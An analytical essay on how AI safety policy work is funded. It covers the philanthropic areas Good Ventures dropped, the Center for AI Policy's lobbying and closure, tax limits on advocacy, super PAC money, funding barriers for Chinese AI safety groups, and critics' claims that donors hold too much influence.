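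The White House may soon give CAISI more influence while reducing its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters hope the move will bring attention and perhaps money. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the industry. The White House could let CAISI publish its test results again, which would cost almost nothing and allow outsiders to judge whether findings were being softened.

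## Policy work that the largest funders do not pay for

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, though it planned to keep increasing its total giving. It said this work made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one programme. One outside estimate put its giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, which would put the funding it ended at less than $30 million a year across all causes.

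Good Ventures said it had expanded too fast for its leaders to keep up. It told the grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and acknowledged that it was probably giving up some very good opportunities. Dustin Moskovitz wrote in an online discussion that every cause took some of his energy, and that political work also made him worry about retribution. A refusal from Good Ventures in these areas was therefore poor evidence that a project was bad.

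Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it stopped funding. Around the start of 2025, Benjamin Todd compiled his own in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. His list included many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally), outreach to high-school students, and organisations from the rationalist community, such as the discussion site LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money. He also mentioned more than 20 think tanks outside the United States. Good Ventures had not dropped these, but many of them avoided its money because they didn't want to seem influenced by an American organisation.

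### What has changed since

| Kind of work | Around the start of 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Good Ventures had stopped funding many of them | It has considered a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work since October 2025, case by case |
| Digital minds | Good Ventures did not fund it | Open to proposals since October 2025 |
| Rationalist organisations | Good Ventures had stopped funding them | Its October 2025 change of policy did not name them |
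| High-school outreach | Good Ventures had stopped funding it | Its October 2025 change of policy did not name it |
| Think tanks outside the US | Many avoided American money | Astralis plans to give $100 million in 2026, for work in Europe and Asia |

Some of Moskovitz's money may be reaching the dropped groups indirectly. He is putting $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, which is about the most that Good Ventures can have withdrawn in a year. The fund's assessors choose the grants, so he doesn't have to study or defend each one. But they also support many other organisations, and the rationalist groups may get only a small part of the money.

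People disagree about whether a lack of money was ever the obstacle to right-of-centre policy work. In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his team had searched for such projects for years and found few that were good enough. He said that other donors had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, available for work that Good Ventures would not support.

A critic replied that the refusal itself could explain the lack of proposals. Someone considering starting a conservative think tank on AI risk will probably first ask who might fund it. If the largest funder won't, and other donors often turn down the grants it refers to them, that person may do something else and never apply. Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently found money for good projects of this kind. Both accounts are consistent with there being few proposals. A sharp rise in applications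 after Good Ventures relaxed its policy in October 2025 would support the critic, but Coefficient Giving has not published the numbers.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. It shut down in 2025 because it could not raise its minimum budget of about $1.6 million a year, or 0.3% of the funding Manifund counted for the whole field that year.

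CAIP began in 2023 with money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. Lightspeed was a project of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, and was meant to help new donors give to causes like this one. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says he stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy cut its support for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. If so, Open Philanthropy's decision also removed a way for other donors to fund this kind of work.

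Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, described its work in a public appeal in May 2025. CAIP had written a model law that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. CAIP's two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and the organisation had held 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years.

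Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe considered the bill relatively uncontroversial. The lack of other endorsements suggests that few people were doing this work.

CAIP cost about $2 million over its lifetime, or $5,000 per meeting if its other work is ignored. Whether that was good value depends on what the meetings changed. CAIP hoped that staff who already knew its proposals would turn to them after an AI disaster. Before such a disaster, a donor could not easily have told whether the work was succeeding or failing.

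In 2024 CAIP's main difficulty was finding people. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed 80 hours to recruit an employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. Some donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half, although total funding for AI safety was growing, and by May it had $150,000 left, just over a month's costs.

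### Why funders refused

Some of the reasons were specific to CAIP. Its first four staff were volunteers with no political experience. A former employee wrote after the closure that it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funders told this employee that these problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy.

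Green-Lowe published the letters he received. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It also said it held 501(c)(4) groups to an especially high standard because political sensitivities and less favourable tax treatment made donors scarce. It wrote that there were now several good advocacy organisations "and not enough donors to fund them all". Longview similarly said it knew of more promising AI policy projects than its donors could pay for.

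Open Philanthropy's rejection letter to CAIP is good evidence that money for advocacy was short in 2025, even though the funder was giving far more to technical research than in the year before. Blaming a shortage of money can be easier than telling applicants that their work is poor, but Open Philanthropy also criticised CAIP's work in the letter, so it had little need of a polite excuse.

Funders also worry that advocacy can do harm. A bad research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, but clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law that Congress never repeals. This is a reasonable argument for holding advocacy grants to a higher standard, but a weaker one for funding very little advocacy, since AI companies lobby Congress anyway and the issue may become partisan even if safety groups stay out of politics.

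### Researchers and advocates on grantmaking teams

Green-Lowe estimated that three people did research on US AI governance for every one who did advocacy, and he listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in enough detail for Congress. He thinks the funders' backgrounds explain much of their caution. In mid-2025 he looked up the careers of staff at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

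He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five close calls and ten people with a little experience, such as an internship. He counted each close call as half an advocate and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, for a total of five advocates. Fifteen people had mainly done research. He added half a researcher for each close call and for three of the people with a little advocacy experience, for a total of 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every advocate.

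The ratio depends heavily on these weights. If only the clear cases count, it is 15 researchers to 1 advocate. If each close call counts entirely as an advocate, it falls to about 2 to 1. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "four to one".

Other choices push the count in both directions. Green-Lowe classed recent graduates as researchers. Where he couldn't tell who worked on policy grants, he included everyone who evaluated grants, so some of the 19 may handle only technical research, which hardly requires political experience. Some of the close calls were jobs that Longview had not yet filled. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous assessors and the outside political experts whom funders consult. He considers many of those experts too junior to help much.

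The count is even weaker as an explanation of who gets money. A private foundation that would owe tax on lobbying grants has little reason to hire lobbyists to assess them, so the law could explain both the shortage of advocacy grants and the shortage of advocates on staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP and several other 501(c)(4) groups, yet one of its assessors told CAIP that he was not a Washington insider and had relied on other people's opinions. The fund's money then came from Jaan Tallinn, whose willingness to pay for such work seems to have mattered more than the assessors' careers.

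Green-Lowe also objects that funders decide informally. He used to run competitions for homelessness grants in which applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn. None of the AI safety funders gave him a comparable score. The Long-Term Future Fund rates applications from −5 to +5, but each assessor decides what the number means. He wants funders to publish their criteria and explain any departures from them in writing.

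One grantmaker replied that applicants would tailor their work to earn points. If a funder rewarded meetings with Congress, for example, lobbyists could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Another had once favoured estimating how much each project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but came to think this was too hard to do well. These are good reasons not to let a formula decide, but less convincing reasons to withhold all detail, because an organisation that doesn't know what its donors expect can't tell whether to change its plans or close.

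Muehlhauser's view of politics partly supports Green-Lowe. In a separate post about the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, Muehlhauser called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. He thought public argument had limited power while the evidence of danger was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 have weakened that point and the case for waiting.

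### Charities with money and advocacy groups without

In 2026 some people in the field began to argue that research charities had plenty of money while 501(c)(4) groups still did not have enough. They urged individual donors to stop giving to research and support lobbying instead.

The tax treatment of donations makes the difference plausible. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given to charity, a $1 million gift to a research charity costs the donor $650,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group costs the full $1 million. The advocacy group then has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be equally attractive. Many donors have also already put money into foundations or donor-advised funds, which can't easily pay for lobbying.

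New wealth from AI companies could widen the gap. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund excludes lobbying, and employees who give shares through donor-advised funds will face the same limits as other donors. If philanthropic giving triples in 2026, as Manifund expects, little of the increase may reach groups like CAIP.

The amount of money that goes to direct advocacy is uncertain. The former CAIP employee looked through published grants in 2025 and found that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy. Allowing for unpublished gifts, the employee was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%, and someone who knew the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%. A 2.5% share would be about $20 million a year using the employee's estimate of total spending, or about $14 million using Manifund's total for 2025. A low share doesn't prove a shortage, since lobbying may need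 much less money than research, which has to pay for computing. Funders gave stronger evidence of a shortage when they said they knew of good groups they could not support.

Not every advocacy group was poor. The Future of Life Institute has its own 501(c)(4) and a large endowment, and it had given a fairly large grant to another group, Encode. There is also a shortage of people. Most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience, and in 2025 no fellowship trained beginners specifically for this work, while more than ten fellowships trained researchers. If lobbying suddenly received $50 million, a lack of experienced staff would probably slow it down, as it does technical research.

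### Two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving estimates that $1 million from an outside donor who follows its recommendations does as much good as another $2 million to $5 million from Good Ventures.

Besides the limits on what Good Ventures can fund, Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the estimate: new donors broaden the coalition behind AI safety, and they add to total funding that it considers too low. Low total funding can't explain the ratio, because it also makes an extra dollar from Good Ventures more valuable. Good Ventures' limits are a more convincing explanation, because when a large donor can't fund an area, good projects there go unfunded long after similar projects elsewhere have received money.

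The estimate also compares gifts that Coefficient Giving has selected with Good Ventures' weakest grants, and Good Ventures' average grant may be several times as good as its weakest. A donor therefore can't assume that just any gift to a neglected area will do two to five times as much good.

The advantage should shrink as other donors arrive. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy began putting more effort into advising them in 2024, when Good Ventures was approaching its intended rate of spending. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes.

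As a rough estimate, Cook and Corlouer's factor of 1.15 for influence implies that the value of the next dollar falls by about 43% when spending doubles. If money for the neglected areas had doubled and nothing else had changed, an advantage of 2 would have fallen to about 1.2, and an advantage of 5 to about 2.9. But Good Ventures' own spending has grown too, which lowers the value of its marginal grant and raises the ratio again. The original range is therefore a poor guide to a gift made in late 2026, especially one to a group that now has several donors.

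### Election money

Some of the gaps are in politics, where the law limits who can give and how much. In the 2026 elections, a person could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The limit is the same for wealthy donors, and charities can't contribute at all. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in September 2026 that billionaires had covered most of the obvious opportunities in AI safety, but that candidates and some partisan groups still needed small donors. He didn't have a good list of them, so the claim is hard to check.

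Super PACs can raise unlimited sums to influence elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, enough to fund the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) for 60 years. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress founded Public First in late 2025 to support AI safeguards and hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the group's advocacy arm.

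These sums are what donors promised or groups hoped to raise, not what either side spent on the 2026 elections. Super PACs have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, so anyone can add up those amounts. Reports on other political work are less useful because a 501(c)(4) usually doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and a company reports its lobbying costs as one total for all subjects. Meta's total, for example, doesn't separate AI from privacy or competition law.

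Even so, the announced sums weaken the claim that supporters of regulation have no political money. Anthropic's $20 million alone is about equal to the former CAIP employee's estimate of annual spending on all direct advocacy. But it came from an AI company, which has its own reasons to prefer some rules over others. Money for election advertising also doesn't pay anyone to explain a draft bill to congressional staff, which was most of what CAIP did.

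### China

Independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, and foreign donors can do little about it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argues that the main obstacle is a lack of resources more than a lack of interest. Its author met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time but saw no way to make a living from it.

Two Chinese laws from 2016 shape what donors can do. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. According to research by Shawn Shieh, cited by ChinaTalk, many Chinese nonprofits received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad before the Overseas NGO Law, and 80% to 90%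 from Chinese sources a few years later.

Those Chinese sources are small. Charities in China received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Lack of wealth explains only part of this gap, because Chinese billionaires own about a quarter as much as American ones but China's charities receive less than a twenty-fifth as much. Companies gave 77% of Chinese donations and individuals 22%, while in the United States companies gave 7% and individuals 67%. The field's American money came mostly from a few rich people with unusual interests, and companies with government business to protect are less likely to fund an unusual cause.

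The $566 million that Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025 equals about 0.1% of American giving in 2023. If Chinese donors gave the same share to AI safety, independent Chinese groups would receive about $21 million a year. That would fund several organisations the size of CAIP, so the small size of China's charitable sector can't fully explain why these groups have almost nothing. The law doesn't stop a Chinese billionaire from supporting a university laboratory, and about 10% of Chinese donations already go to scientific research. Lack of interest among the rich may therefore matter more than ChinaTalk suggests, even if many young researchers are keen.

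The state pays for most of the AI safety work that exists in China. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the risks of advanced AI. It also builds its own models, so safety research has to compete with model development for money and staff. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes started in February 2025 as a network of people employed elsewhere, and it has no separate budget. These bodies can do important research, but they are less likely to support a young person with an idea that officials don't yet take seriously.

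More money for AI safety in the West will do little to help independent Chinese groups while these rules remain in force. Todd noted that some opportunities in China were open only to Chinese citizens. A Chinese donor could probably do more there with a few million dollars than Coefficient Giving could with a hundred times as much.

### The charge of too much influence

David Sacks and other critics make the opposite complaint, that donors worried about AI already have too much power over policy. Their best evidence is a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. A congressional office with no AI specialist may rely heavily on a fellow whose salary comes from outside, and voters are unlikely to know who pays it.

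Defenders reply that Congress badly needs technical advice, that fellows work for the offices that choose them, and that AI companies can afford far more lobbyists. They can also argue that a network that controlled AI policy would have got more from Congress, which has not passed anything like CAIP's model law and kept the budget of its AI testing centre at $10 million for three years.

The critics are right that a small group of donors has had real influence. A campaign with philanthropic backing helped stop a moratorium on state AI laws, and Muehlhauser himself credits quiet work by a few dozen people with helping to bring about export controls and government testing institutes. Whether the donors have too much influence depends partly on whether one thinks those policies were good, and partly on how much influence the companies would have had without the donors.

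Green-Lowe and Sacks can both be partly right. Because foundations can't freely pay for lobbying, their money goes to research, fellowships and expert advice. This work can influence policy for years without attracting much attention, so it looks suspicious when a journalist describes it. An advocacy group that openly asks Congress for a particular law is easier for voters to judge but harder to fund.

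Funders could answer part of the complaint by publishing every grant that pays for someone to work in or advise a government. Having more donors would also help, because any single couple's views would then matter less. But press attention may be discouraging donors. A government relations specialist who responded to Green-Lowe's appeal thought that efforts to link advocacy groups to their backers had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work, and suggested that small donations might help make up the shortfall.
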